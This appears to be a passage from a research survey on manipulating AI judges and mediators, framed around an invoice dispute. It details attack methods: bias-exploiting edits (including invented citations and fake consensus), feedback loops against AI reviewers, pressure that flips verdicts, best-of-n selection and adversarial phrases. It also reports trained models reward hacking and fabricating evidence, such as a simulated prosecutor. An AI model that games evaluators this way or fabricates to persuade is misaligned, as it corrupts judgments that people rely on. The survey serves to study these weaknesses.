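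*AppliedScientist* (2026) goes further. There, an AI system revised papers in response to an AI reviewer, and the best revision of each paper scored 1.16 points above the original on average. A separate AI reviewer recorded the same upward trend, which the paper takes as a sign of genuine gains in quality. I don't think that follows, since two AI reviewers can share the same tastes. In the 60 papers that Baumann and colleagues studied, the scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. (The human reviewers hardly agreed with one another either, at 0.14, so they are a noisy standard.)

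The laundering experiment can't show whether the rewritten papers deserved higher scores, because the rewriter could fix confusing passages as well as add hype. Baumann and colleagues answer this objection mainly by arguing that unsupervised rewriting exposes authors to charges of misconduct and makes papers more alike. Those are reasons to discourage the practice, but a clearer paper might still deserve a higher score.

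The abstract study has two better arguments. First, scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, though a reviewer who understands a method better may reasonably find it sounder. Second, the rewritten abstracts were no more fluent than the originals, but the study measured fluency by how predictable the text was to GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, and that is a poor measure of clarity. The study also assumes that human experts would rate both versions of a paper about equally.

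Designs that push the same text in two directions are more informative. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also had Opus 5 write grammatical versions with features typical of either native or non-native academic English. Reviewers scored the two almost identically. The test was able to detect a preference, because when the researchers told three of the reviewers to give substantial weight to style, the native versions won 2.2 to 6.8 times as often as they lost. Together with the near-zero effect of linguistic complexity, this suggests that good prose by itself does little to raise scores from current AI reviewers. They respond more to how strongly a paper states its claims and how prominently it displays its evidence.

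Even so, the AI reviewers' lower scores for the hedged papers may have been reasonable. Those versions contained 13.6 hedges per thousand words, against 1.5 in the originals, and hedging that often does seem to weaken a paper's claims. An automated check of factual consistency also scored the hedged versions lowest of the four kinds of rewrite, and their scores rose when the researchers removed the hedges. A more decisive test would have human experts score both versions blind, alongside the AI reviewers.

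In a dispute, a hedge is often part of the evidence. Suppose a contractor's draft says, "I think the floor was already uneven when we started," and a chatbot shortens this to "The floor was already uneven." If the contractor measured the floor, "I think" was only a habit of speech, and cutting it is fair. If the contractor was guessing, the edit presents that guess to the mediator as fact.

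## How much more does a party gain by rewriting against the judge's feedback?

A party that can see the judge's response can test its guess about what the judge will like and try again. It submits a draft to the judge, reads the score and any comments, revises the draft and repeats. Each revision starts from the highest-scoring version so far. The party continues until the score stops rising or it runs out of queries.

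The contractor could run this loop at home by having a chatbot play the mediator. Most experiments give the attacker an advantage over this setup by letting it query the same judge that gives the final score, so their results show the most the loop can achieve.

A score can rise in this loop even if the feedback is no help to the writer. Rewriting alone may help, as it did in the peer-review experiments, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. To measure the value of feedback, researchers have to compare the loop with a simpler baseline, such as one rewrite, many rewrites without feedback, or repeated scoring of the same text.

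### Learning from scores alone

*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) presents BITE, a program that receives only a score from the judge. It can edit an answer in eight ways, each of which exploits a known bias. It can make the tone cheerful, add redundant sentences, apply markdown, add an emoji, reformat the answer as labeled data fields (JSON), add an irrelevant fact, cite an authority, or claim that most people agree.

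Choosing among the edits is a bandit problem, a name that comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler with a limited number of pulls has to divide them between trying new machines and playing the one that has paid best so far. Each of BITE's edits is one machine, or arm. In a contextual bandit the gambler also gets some information before each pull, which here is the current text. One round goes like this:

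1. BITE keeps a pool of up to three high-scoring versions and picks one of them at random.
2. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, converts the question and that version into a vector x.
3. A selection rule called LinUCB picks an edit.
4. A small language model makes the edit, and the judge scores the result.
5. The reward is the new score minus the score of the version that BITE started from. BITE updates its estimate for that edit, adds the new version to the pool and drops the lowest scorer if the pool now holds more than three.

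The selection rule picks the edit b with the highest value of:

xᵀθ_b + α√(xᵀA_b⁻¹x)

The first term is the reward BITE expects from the edit. It multiplies each number in x by a learned weight in θ_b and adds the results. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, scaled by the constant α. The matrix A_b records the contexts in which BITE has tried edit b. It starts as the identity matrix, and each use of the edit adds xxᵀ to it, so the bonus shrinks as BITE tries the edit more often. The learned weights are θ_b = A_b⁻¹v_b, where v_b is the running sum of each reward times its context.

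Versions of the same statement have very similar vectors. If x is a fixed vector of length one, the rule simplifies to:

total reward ÷ (n + 1) + α ÷ √(n + 1)

Here n is the number of times BITE has tried the edit. Suppose α is 1, and markdown has gained the contractor 3 points in four tries. Its value is 3/5 + 1/√5, or about 1.05. An emoji, tried once without gain, has a value of 0.71, and JSON, which BITE hasn't tried, has a value of 1, so BITE picks markdown again. If markdown gains nothing this time, its value falls to 0.91 and BITE tries JSON next.

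The researchers ran BITE for up to 25 rounds per answer against five judges (o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B), using questions from two chatbot benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the starting answers. BITE raised the score in more than 65% of cases, and the researchers reported a gain of one to two points on a nine-point scale. That figure seems to include pairwise comparisons, which have narrower scales. When the judges graded answers from 1 to 9, the average rose from 6.35 to 8.55 on AlpacaEval and from 6.09 to 8.50 on Arena-Hard.

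They also tried three simpler methods. The table shows the average gain in these grades, across both benchmarks and across factual and open-ended questions.

| Method | How it uses the judge's scores | Average gain (9-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite for clarity | Not at all | +1.4 |
| 25 rounds of the same kind of rewrite | To keep the best versions | +1.9 |
| 25 rounds of style edits chosen at random | To keep the best versions | +2.6 |
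| BITE | To keep the best versions and choose the edits | +2.7 |

Learning which edits to choose added only about 0.1 points. Most of the gain over a single rewrite came from trying many different edits and keeping whatever scored well. Some of the gain was also luck, because the measure was the highest score any version received during the search. The pattern was similar for AI-written research papers, whose average score from five AI reviewers rose from 6.46 to 7.36 with random edits and to 7.52 with BITE.

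BITE probably has too little time to learn. The published algorithm starts with blank estimates for each question, so 25 rounds allow about three tries per edit. A theorem in the paper limits BITE's regret, the reward it loses by not always choosing the best edit. The limit grows in proportion to dK√T, plus a term for how badly a linear formula fits the judge. Here d is the length of x (384 for the paper's embedding model), K is the number of edits and T is the number of rounds. With 8 edits and 25 rounds, the first term is 15,360 before constants, but BITE could lose at most a few hundred points in that many rounds. The limit is therefore too high to be useful for a search this short.

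Two of BITE's eight edits involve made-up claims. The instruction for the authority edit asks for an invented book citation, and the example for the "most people agree" edit claims that 80% of previous evaluators gave the answer 10 out of 10. The contractor would have to drop both to keep to the facts, and would probably gain less from the other six than the table shows. Those six include formatting and extra length, and all five judges tended to reward italics and longer answers. Gemini and Qwen also rewarded special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek penalized them.

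### Learning from written reviews

BITE never sees why a judge gave a score. An AI reviewer of research papers also writes comments, and Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, built a loop that uses them, which they call adversarial repackaging. To keep the attacker from changing the science, they divided each paper into three zones:

- The free zone covers the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. The attacker may rewrite these parts but may not add claims that the original paper doesn't support.
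- The limited zone covers descriptions of the methods and analysis of the results. The attacker may rephrase and reorganize them but must keep the facts.
- The fixed zone covers data, tables, figures, equations, proofs and numerical results, which the attacker may not touch.

The contract, photos, dates and sums in the invoice dispute would belong in the fixed zone. The contractor's account of the work would go in the limited zone, and the opening paragraph and the argument about what is fair would go in the free zone.

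The attack starts with three AI reviews of the original paper and runs for up to eight rounds. In each round, an AI agent lists the complaints and compliments that recur in the reviews. For the unresolved complaints, it chooses from 21 editing strategies, avoiding any that have already backfired. It then edits the paper, preserving what the reviews praised, and the AI reviewer writes three new reviews.

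A separate judge model compares the new reviews with the reviews of the original. It rates the change in the paper's perceived strengths and the change in the severity of its weaknesses, each from −10 to +10. A new version has to pass a test before it can replace the best one so far. Strengths must rise by more than 1, severity must not rise by 1 or more, and the first change minus the second must exceed 0.8. The version must then also beat the current best on this score:

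0.8 × average rating + 0.2 × (change in strengths − change in severity)

A version with an average rating of 5, strengths up by 3 and severity down by 2 would score 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.

The papers came from a collection of more than 500 recent preprints that scored neither very low nor very high with AI reviewers. An attack counted as a success if the rating rose by at least one point out of ten. Averaged over three reviewer models, 75.1% of attacks succeeded and the mean gain was 1.21 points. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings rose the most, from 3.80 to 5.27, and GPT-5 mini's rose the least, from 5.12 to 6.03.

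On a subset of the papers, the researchers compared the attack with three simpler ones, including the single full rewrite that Baumann and colleagues call paper laundering. Each cell shows the average gain, with the success rate in brackets.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One full rewrite after one round of reviews | +0.33 (30%) | +0.25 (28%) |
| Eight rounds of rewriting only the abstract | +0.46 (37%) | +0.27 (30%) |
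| Eight rounds with a fixed set of strategies | +0.90 (53%) | +0.55 (42%) |
| Adversarial repackaging | +1.53 (87%) | +1.02 (73%) |

The version with fixed strategies made as many queries as the full attack, so it is the best control for the value of adapting to the reviews. It gained two to three times as much as a single rewrite. Choosing edits in response to the reviews, and screening each new version for better reviews, added about half a point more. That is several times what BITE gained by learning, probably because a review identifies the problem, while a score shows only whether the last edit helped.

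Luck explains little of the gain here. When a model reviewed the same paper three times, its scores had an average standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.28, depending on the model. Each round used the average of three reviews, so if the paper never changed, the best of eight rounds would score at most about 0.2 points higher than a typical one. Luck would explain more of the gain with a noisier judge, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash.

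### Why praise rose more easily than criticism fell

The new reviews praised the paper more strongly in 86.1% of rounds. Their criticism was milder in 68.4% of rounds and harsher in the other 31.6%. Both the praise and the criticism grew stronger in 18.4% of rounds. Among the rounds that raised the overall score, 15.8% also brought harsher criticism.

One paper's reviews suggest why. The paper proposed a way to measure the quality of simplified maps of complex data, and its rating rose from 3 to 6 without any new experiments. The revised text described its two datasets as "complementary data regimes," and the reviewer repeated the phrase as a strength. The reviewer had first said the paper addressed a gap, but now said it was the first to address a fundamental one, which also matched the new wording. An attacker can therefore create praise by writing it into the paper. But a complaint is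 often about something missing, such as a third dataset, which the attacker can't supply without changing the evidence. The attacker can only explain the omission or present it differently, which may draw more attention to it.

Some complaints did soften or disappear. After the attacker added a paragraph on why one comparison was impractical, the reviewer softened its complaint that the comparison was missing. The attacker also planted minor limitations in the discussion, and two of them turned up as criticisms in the new review. Yang, Sha and colleagues describe this as steering the criticism, and it probably was. Another of their examples is weaker, because a complaint about a missing analysis of computing cost disappeared after the attacker added one, which looks like an ordinary improvement to the paper.

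Changing how the paper presented its place in the field worked better than polishing its sentences. The attack kept 49.3% of the versions from rounds that rewrote the related work section and 44.9% from rounds that expanded the discussion, compared with 27.8% from rounds that polished sentences and 30.8% across all rounds. Most rounds probably combined several edits, so these figures don't isolate the effect of any single edit, but they fit the earlier finding that framing the evidence matters more than fancy vocabulary.

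Scores for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments stalled at around 5.0 to 5.5, and most of the improvement came in the first few rounds. Yang, Sha and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers still respond at least partly to real shortcomings. The uneven tiles and the three-week delay would probably limit the contractor in the same way. Better framing might raise the mediator's figure for a while, but it wouldn't change the photos or the dates.

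The gain of 1.21 points also overstates what presentation alone can do. Three people compared 30 papers before and after the attack, without knowing which version was which, and judged that the scientific content had survived in only 20. The experimental setup scored 1.93 out of 2 for preservation, but the conclusions and main claims scored 0.97. One of the attack's 21 strategies removes direct admissions that the experiments fall short.

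### Paraphrased abstracts and routine revision

*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) used many more queries and changed much less text, only the abstract. In each of 32 steps, a model is given the previous paraphrases with their average scores and writes eight new ones. A filter removes any that drift too far from the original meaning or read much less naturally. The AI reviewer then scores the whole paper eight times with each remaining abstract, for a total of up to 32 × 8 × 8 = 2,048 reviews per paper.

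Kaneko also tested the same number of paraphrases written without feedback. On ICLR-format papers, which are scored from 0 to 10, the originals averaged 4.2 and the plain paraphrases 4.6. With feedback the average was 5.2 to 6.4, depending mainly on which model wrote the paraphrases. Feedback therefore added between 0.6 and 1.8 points to the 0.4 that came from paraphrasing. The results for four other conferences followed the same pattern.

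The abstracts kept their meaning better than the repackaged papers did. Three PhD students rated how well 64 of the abstracts had kept their meaning, and the averages were 1.7 to 1.8 out of 2, against 1.5 to 1.8 for the plain paraphrases. This is the strongest evidence here that feedback can raise a score without changing the facts. The attack is also expensive, and it was much weaker on a smaller budget. Yang, Sha and colleagues reproduced it with 24 candidate abstracts per paper and got the gains of 0.27 and 0.46 in the table above.

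*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) simulated something closer to ordinary revision, using 984 papers submitted to the main reviewing system for language-processing conferences. About a third of the papers had been rejected. One model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed each paper and edited it in response, for ten rounds. When the prompt allowed only superficial edits, 36% of the papers ended with a higher score and 22% with a lower one.

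Most of those increases would probably have happened without editing. When the same model reviewed the unedited papers repeatedly, 27% received a higher score and 28% a lower one. The share of papers that improved was therefore only nine percentage points higher with editing than without it. The average effect of editing was statistically significant but small, at 0.2 standard deviations, and larger among rejected papers, at 0.32.

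The loop in *Review Arcade* has weaknesses that a determined party could avoid. It never returns to an earlier version, so a bad edit stays in the paper unless a later one fixes it. It makes only one type of edit per round. Its feedback is also very noisy. With the loop's prompt, Qwen3.6-35B gave 79% of the papers at least two different scores across three reviews. An editor that responds to every review will spend much of its effort on noise.

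When the prompt let the editor make up evidence, 36% of papers improved and 28% got worse, and the average effect was half that of superficial edits. The editor mostly added descriptions of experiments that had never taken place. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that these additions may have contradicted the rest of the paper, and that the model's safety training may have kept it from inventing stronger evidence.

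### Arguing with the judge after the verdict

In the loops described so far, the judge reads each version as if it were new. But in a mediation, a party can also respond to the mediator's proposal. *Jagged Judges* (Meta, August 2026) tests how firmly judges keep to their verdicts when someone argues with them, using a method called the Wiggle Framework.

Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave verdicts on 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a chatbot's reply was safe or whether a person had written a text, and were then put under pressure. For yes-or-no verdicts, any change counted as a flip. On a five-point scale, the verdict had to move at least two points, or from the midpoint to one of the extremes.

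In some tests, the attacker pressed the judge with scripted messages for up to ten turns. In the mildest script, the attacker asked whether the judge was sure. In others, the attacker gave a counterargument or cited an invented expert. The most effective script described three invented reviewers who all disagreed with the judge. Averaged over the nine judges, this script flipped between 25% and 71% of yes-or-no verdicts, depending on the task. Switching between scripts was less effective than using the invented reviewers alone.

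In the hardest test, another AI model acted as a persuader. It saw the judge's instructions, the item and the whole conversation, and wrote a new argument each turn for up to ten turns. Again depending on the task, 62% to 91% of verdicts flipped for at least one of three persuader models, though a disputant would probably use just one. With a single persuader, judges had dropped about half of their verdicts on average after ten turns. Against judges from other companies, the three persuaders succeeded 36%, 47% and 62% of the time.

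The researchers checked how often verdicts changed without any pressure by repeating the question, adding a random string to the prompt or swapping the order of two arguments. The rate was 2% to 9%, depending on the judge, so the flips under pressure were mostly not noise. The researchers had also deliberately chosen borderline items, which could inflate the results, so they repeated one safety task with 100 unfiltered items. Scripted pressure flipped 12% to 20% of those verdicts, compared with 18% to 29% on the borderline items, but the adaptive persuaders did as well as before, at 70%.

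On the tasks with known answers, 56% to 63% of the flips under scripted pressure moved away from the right answer, as did 70% of those with the persuader. This could happen even if bad arguments worked no better than good ones, because the persuader always argued against the judge's first verdict, whether or not it was right. If a judge starts out right 70% of the time, and the persuader flips right and wrong verdicts at the same rate, then 70% of the flips will be errors. The judge may therefore have been about as easy to talk out of right verdicts as wrong ones, which would still be a problem in a mediator.

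Reasoning before answering seems to help judges keep their verdicts under pressure. The three judges with reasoning switched on (Grok 4.1 Reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were the most stable of the nine. They kept 79% to 81% of their verdicts on average, against 42% for GPT-5, the least stable. The comparison partly reflects differences between companies, but Grok 4.1 without reasoning kept only 65%.

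Verdicts were also much more likely to flip when the nine models had disagreed about the item from the start. In a dispute, close cases would therefore be the easiest to flip. The study didn't put people under the same pressure, so it can't show whether a human mediator would hold out longer.

The persuader had an advantage that parties to a dispute often lack, because nobody argued back. In a joint session, the homeowner could answer the contractor's points as they came up. Adri's private chats are closer to the experiment's conditions, because if the contractor pasted a chatbot's arguments into one, the homeowner might not see them before the proposal arrived.

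## What happens when a party drafts many versions and submits the best-scoring one?

A party that can't query the real judge can also use a proxy judge to choose among drafts. The contractor asks a chatbot for ten versions of the statement, all with the same facts. A second chatbot, acting as the proxy, proposes a figure for each version, and the contractor submits the one with the highest figure. Researchers call this best-of-n, where n is the number of drafts. The contractor doesn't revise the drafts in response to feedback, so the gain depends only on how many there are, how much they differ, and how well the proxy predicts the real mediator's figure.

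### The expected gain

Let P be the figure the proxy proposes for a draft, and R the figure the real mediator would propose for it. Suppose that P and R are jointly normal across drafts of the same statement, which means that each follows a bell curve and that R is a straight-line function of P plus noise. Then:

R = μ + ρ × σ × Z + e

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the real figure across drafts, and ρ is the correlation between P and R. Z is the number of standard deviations by which the draft's proxy figure exceeds the average. e is the part of R that the proxy can't predict, and it averages zero whatever Z is.

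The contractor submits the draft with the highest Z. Since e is unrelated to Z, its average for the chosen draft is still zero, and the expected gain over submitting one draft at random is:

expected gain = ρ × σ × mₙ

The multiplier mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred.

For the invoice, suppose the mediator's proposal varies across equally true drafts with a standard deviation of $600, and the correlation is 0.6. Both numbers are illustrative, not measured. Submitting the best-scoring of ten drafts would then gain the party 0.6 × $600 × 1.54, or about $554.

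| Drafts | Multiplier mₙ | Expected gain | Gain per extra draft since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $0 | |
| 2 | 0.56 | $202 | $202 |
| 10 | 1.54 | $554 | $44 |
| 100 | 2.51 | $904 | $3.89 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | $1,166 | $0.29 |

Each additional draft helps less, for two reasons. After n drafts, the chance that the next one beats them all is only 1/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 drafts is equally likely to be the best. When a new draft wins, it also tends to win by less, because the tail of a bell curve thins out quickly. The best draft's expected gain over an average draft, measured in standard deviations, never exceeds √(2 log n), with a natural logarithm, which grows very slowly. Doubling the gain from ten drafts would take more than 500 drafts.

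A better proxy helps more than extra drafts. If the correlation were 0.9, ten drafts would gain $832, about as much as sixty drafts at 0.6. The gain depends just as much on the spread σ, so ten drafts that open with different facts and organize the argument differently should do better than ten light paraphrases.

### Which correlation counts

The correlation in the formula is between two models' scores for drafts of the same statement. Two models may rank contractors very similarly by the strength of their cases but give different rankings to ten statements of the same case.

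The difference can be large. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and compared its scores with reference scores for quality. The correlation was 0.47 across all responses but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Submitting GPT-5's favorite achieved 21% of a perfect judge's gain over a random pick. The formula gives 27%, since a perfect judge has a correlation of one. If the contractor's proxy had a correlation of only 0.27 with the real mediator, ten drafts would gain about $249.

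Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, so two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 which response was better cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad response, which made the task easier, and the advantage was less consistent with four candidates. Even so, the contractor would probably do better to have the chatbot compare drafts two at a time than score each one.

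### When more selection makes things worse

The winning draft usually does worse with the real mediator than its proxy score predicts. Suppose the proxy's figure equals the real mediator's figure plus independent noise. With a correlation of 0.6, the proxy's figures have a standard deviation of $1,000, and the proxy rates the best of ten drafts $1,540 better than average. Only 36% of that improvement (the square of the correlation) is real, which gives the same $554 as before. The rest is noise that favored the winning draft by chance.

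Noise of this kind can shrink the gain but can't make it negative. Overoptimization is worse because, past some point, the proxy's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off or falls. This can happen when a proxy is reliable for ordinary texts but not for strange ones, and the winning text can be stranger when a party writes more drafts. For example, a proxy that favors longer answers may keep rewarding length even when the answers are absurdly long.

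Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, mostly on those labels. As they optimized answers against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning (training a model to produce text that earns a higher score), the gold score rose at first and later fell.

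To put different amounts of selection on one scale, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of chosen texts has moved from the original distribution. It is the average, over the chosen texts, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made each text. For best-of-n it has a simple form. Let u be the share of possible drafts that score below a given draft. For an ordinary draft, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, while for the best of n its density is n × uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density:

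KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the winning draft. The divergence is 1.40 for ten drafts and 3.62 for a hundred.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression is an upper bound on the true divergence. If a model can write only two texts, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large n gets. The expression is nearly exact when drafts rarely repeat, as is normal for a statement of several paragraphs.

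With d as the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-n followed this law:

reward = d × (a − b × d)

The constant a sets how fast the reward rises at first, and b sets how quickly overoptimization reduces it. The slope of the curve, a − 2bd, reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the reward peaks at a²/(4b). The whole gain is gone at d = a/b, twice the distance of the peak. The formula was chosen from data with up to 1,000 drafts, and it predicted the results well in a later test with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so a party could choose from more drafts before the reward fell.

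Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25, with the reward in standard deviations of the gold score. The reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 150 drafts. With 1,000 drafts it falls only to 0.95, and erasing the gain entirely would take about 24 million. At these values, a disputant who writes a hundred drafts would lose far more to diminishing returns than to overoptimization. But a and b depend on the proxy, and nobody has fitted them for a chatbot standing in for an AI mediator.

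Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each training step starts from the model produced by the last one. The law fitted to reinforcement learning is d × (a − b × log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same law fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

The newest of these laws, from *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), also accounts for the proxy's training data. The paper models the task as choosing among independent normal draws and proves that the gain can't exceed σ × √(2 × KL), however good the proxy is. For ten drafts this ceiling is 1.67σ, and best-of-n with a perfect proxy already achieves 1.54σ. The paper also proves a second ceiling, which rises with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons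 used to train the proxy. In experiments with up to 8,192 answers per prompt and up to 300,000 training comparisons, the best achievable gain followed that curve closely, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. On either curve, if a firm trained a proxy on a mediator's past decisions, each additional decision would soon add much less to the gain.

### Checking the result with a second judge

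A model supplied the gold score in both sets of experiments, so the results don't show what happens when the proxy is a language-model judge reading open-ended text. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and science questions. A language model graded each answer against a checklist during training, and three frontier models from different companies graded the same answers for the evaluation.

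With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training score rose steeply while the panel's score rose much less and leveled off. At the first checkpoint, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the medical checklist items for which the model had newly earned credit, and by the end it rejected 65%. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share on medical questions stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

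A consistent bias in one judge can't explain why one curve rises while the other falls, because it would shift that judge's whole curve by a constant (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026).

Overall quality fell even with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklist, but preferred the original's on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 2.91 points less concise and 0.85 points less factually correct. About 90% of the checklist's weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and little of it penalized errors or padding. A mediator's template that lists factors to look for could have the same weakness, since a long statement that mentions every factor would do well on it.

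### Tuning text to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on best-of-n for persuasive text because people were the final judges. In its experiments, language models tried to change the political views of almost 77,000 British adults. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model then wrote at least 12 replies, and the tuned GPT-4o picked the one with the highest predicted effect.

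With open-source Llama models, this selection moved people's opinions by a further 2.32 points on a 100-point scale. For the smallest Llama model, it raised the total effect from about 6 points to 9. With frontier models from OpenAI and xAI, the average gain was 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that these models' replies may vary less (a smaller σ in the formula), which would leave less to select from.

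Selection made the Llama models' replies more persuasive but cut the share of accurate claims in them by 2.22 percentage points. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making more factual claims, because the selected replies contained more such claims and the number of claims best predicted how persuasive a conversation was. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

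Choosing the best-scoring draft can also make a drafting error more likely to appear in the submission. Suppose one draft in ten states the contractor's guess about the floor as fact, and the proxy always scores such drafts above the rest. The best of ten drafts then contains the error 65% of the time, and the best of a hundred almost always does. A contractor who reads only the winning draft can still catch the error by checking that draft against the photos and dates, but should expect to find one more often than in a draft picked at random.

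A party with more resources could instead use reinforcement learning, so that the model writes persuasively on the first try. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a simpler method, training a model on whichever of its own messages a simulated audience preferred. In simulation, one trained Llama model's sales pitches beat the original model's 55.9% of the time, and real people preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Disinformation in a second model's social media posts rose more, from 1.66% to 4.79%. The researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful.

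That close match between simulated and real buyers may not hold elsewhere. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared the arguments that models judged would change someone's mind with those that had actually done so, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to credibility signals and staying on topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. This mismatch matters less when the mediator is an AI, because the audience is then a model.

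*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a legal dispute. It used 1,221 criminal cases from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence for each case, and a larger model played a juror. After each of three exchanges, the juror reported the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward was the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

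Against a juror who started at 10%, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised the probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after only 100 training steps. It made up about one piece of evidence per case before training and more than six afterward. It also misrepresented real evidence and pressed the juror to update its belief more often. These tactics were among those most strongly associated with a larger shift, but so were some honest ones, including logical argument, and the reward didn't distinguish between the two kinds.

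Defining the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Training the model to recognize its own fabrications made it almost perfect at spotting them but barely changed how often it cheated. Penalizing each forbidden tactic cut their number by 57%, but the shift in the juror's belief grew by only 27% during training, compared with about 75% without the penalty. Results were better when the model first learned from honest examples written by a stronger model. A disputant who keeps to the facts therefore misses much of the gain from this kind of training.

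The experiment favored the prosecutor. The juror heard no defense lawyer, and the same model played the juror and labeled the forbidden tactics, so it may have missed some it found convincing.

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a persuader with rewards based on a simulated listener's probabilities, which requires access to the listener's internals. Their model won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, against 25.8% for the best off-the-shelf model. But in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model trained to persuade by reinforcement learning still fell short of frontier models. The contractor would probably get more from using a better chatbot than from training a small one.

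### When both parties tune

The homeowner can also write ten drafts. If the homeowner's proxy is as good as the contractor's and the drafts have the same spread, the two sides' expected gains of $554 would cancel out, and the proposal would again average $7,000.

The judge might become more accurate if both parties do this, provided the results of Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, carry over. They asked judges questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Models that had read the story argued for the right or the wrong answer. To make the arguments more persuasive, the researchers generated up to 16 versions of each and had another model choose one. When one model argued alone, for the wrong answer half the time, choosing from more versions made the judge less accurate. When two models argued for opposite answers,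 it made the judge more accurate, because the side with the right answer gained more from it. With the best of 16 arguments, a language-model judge was right 76% of the time after a debate and 54% after hearing one side. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after hearing one side.

This kind of reinforcement doesn't seem to require the parties to answer each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training the debaters made the judge about four percentage points more accurate. A judge that read one speech from each side, with no rebuttals, was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% after a full debate. Reading one speech from each side is close to what an AI mediator does when it reads two written statements.

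But these questions had known right answers. In the study by Khan and colleagues, software also checked every quotation against the story, so the judge knew which ones to trust. The mediator has no such check on the contractor's account of the floor. The benefit also depends on both sides tuning their submissions about equally well. If the homeowner submits a plain first draft against the contractor's best of a hundred, the mediator's position is closer to that of the judge who heard only one side.

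## Can automated search find words that win whatever the text says?

Even the best of a hundred drafts is an ordinary statement about the case, but a search program can pick words purely for their effect on the judge's output. Sometimes it finds a short string, which researchers call a universal adversarial phrase, that raises the score of almost any text. The contractor wouldn't need to run the search, because a phrase copied from a website would work just as well.

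For several judges, researchers have found phrases that win regardless of the text's content. How well these phrases work depends on the judge's format and on how much of the judge the searcher can see.

### Adding one word at a time

Raina and colleagues published the first study of universal phrases against language-model judges. Their judge ranks a group of N texts, such as 16 summaries of the same news article, and the attacker adds a phrase δ to the end of one of them. To measure the phrase, they attack each text in turn while leaving its rivals alone, and they average the resulting ranks over M groups:

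average rank(δ) = (1 ÷ NM) × Σₘ Σₙ rankₘₙ(δ)

Here rankₘₙ(δ) is the place of text n in group m when it contains the phrase, where 1 is best. In a group of 16, a useless phrase leaves the average at 8.5, and a perfect one brings it down to 1. Because the average covers many texts, a phrase that helps only one of them scores badly.

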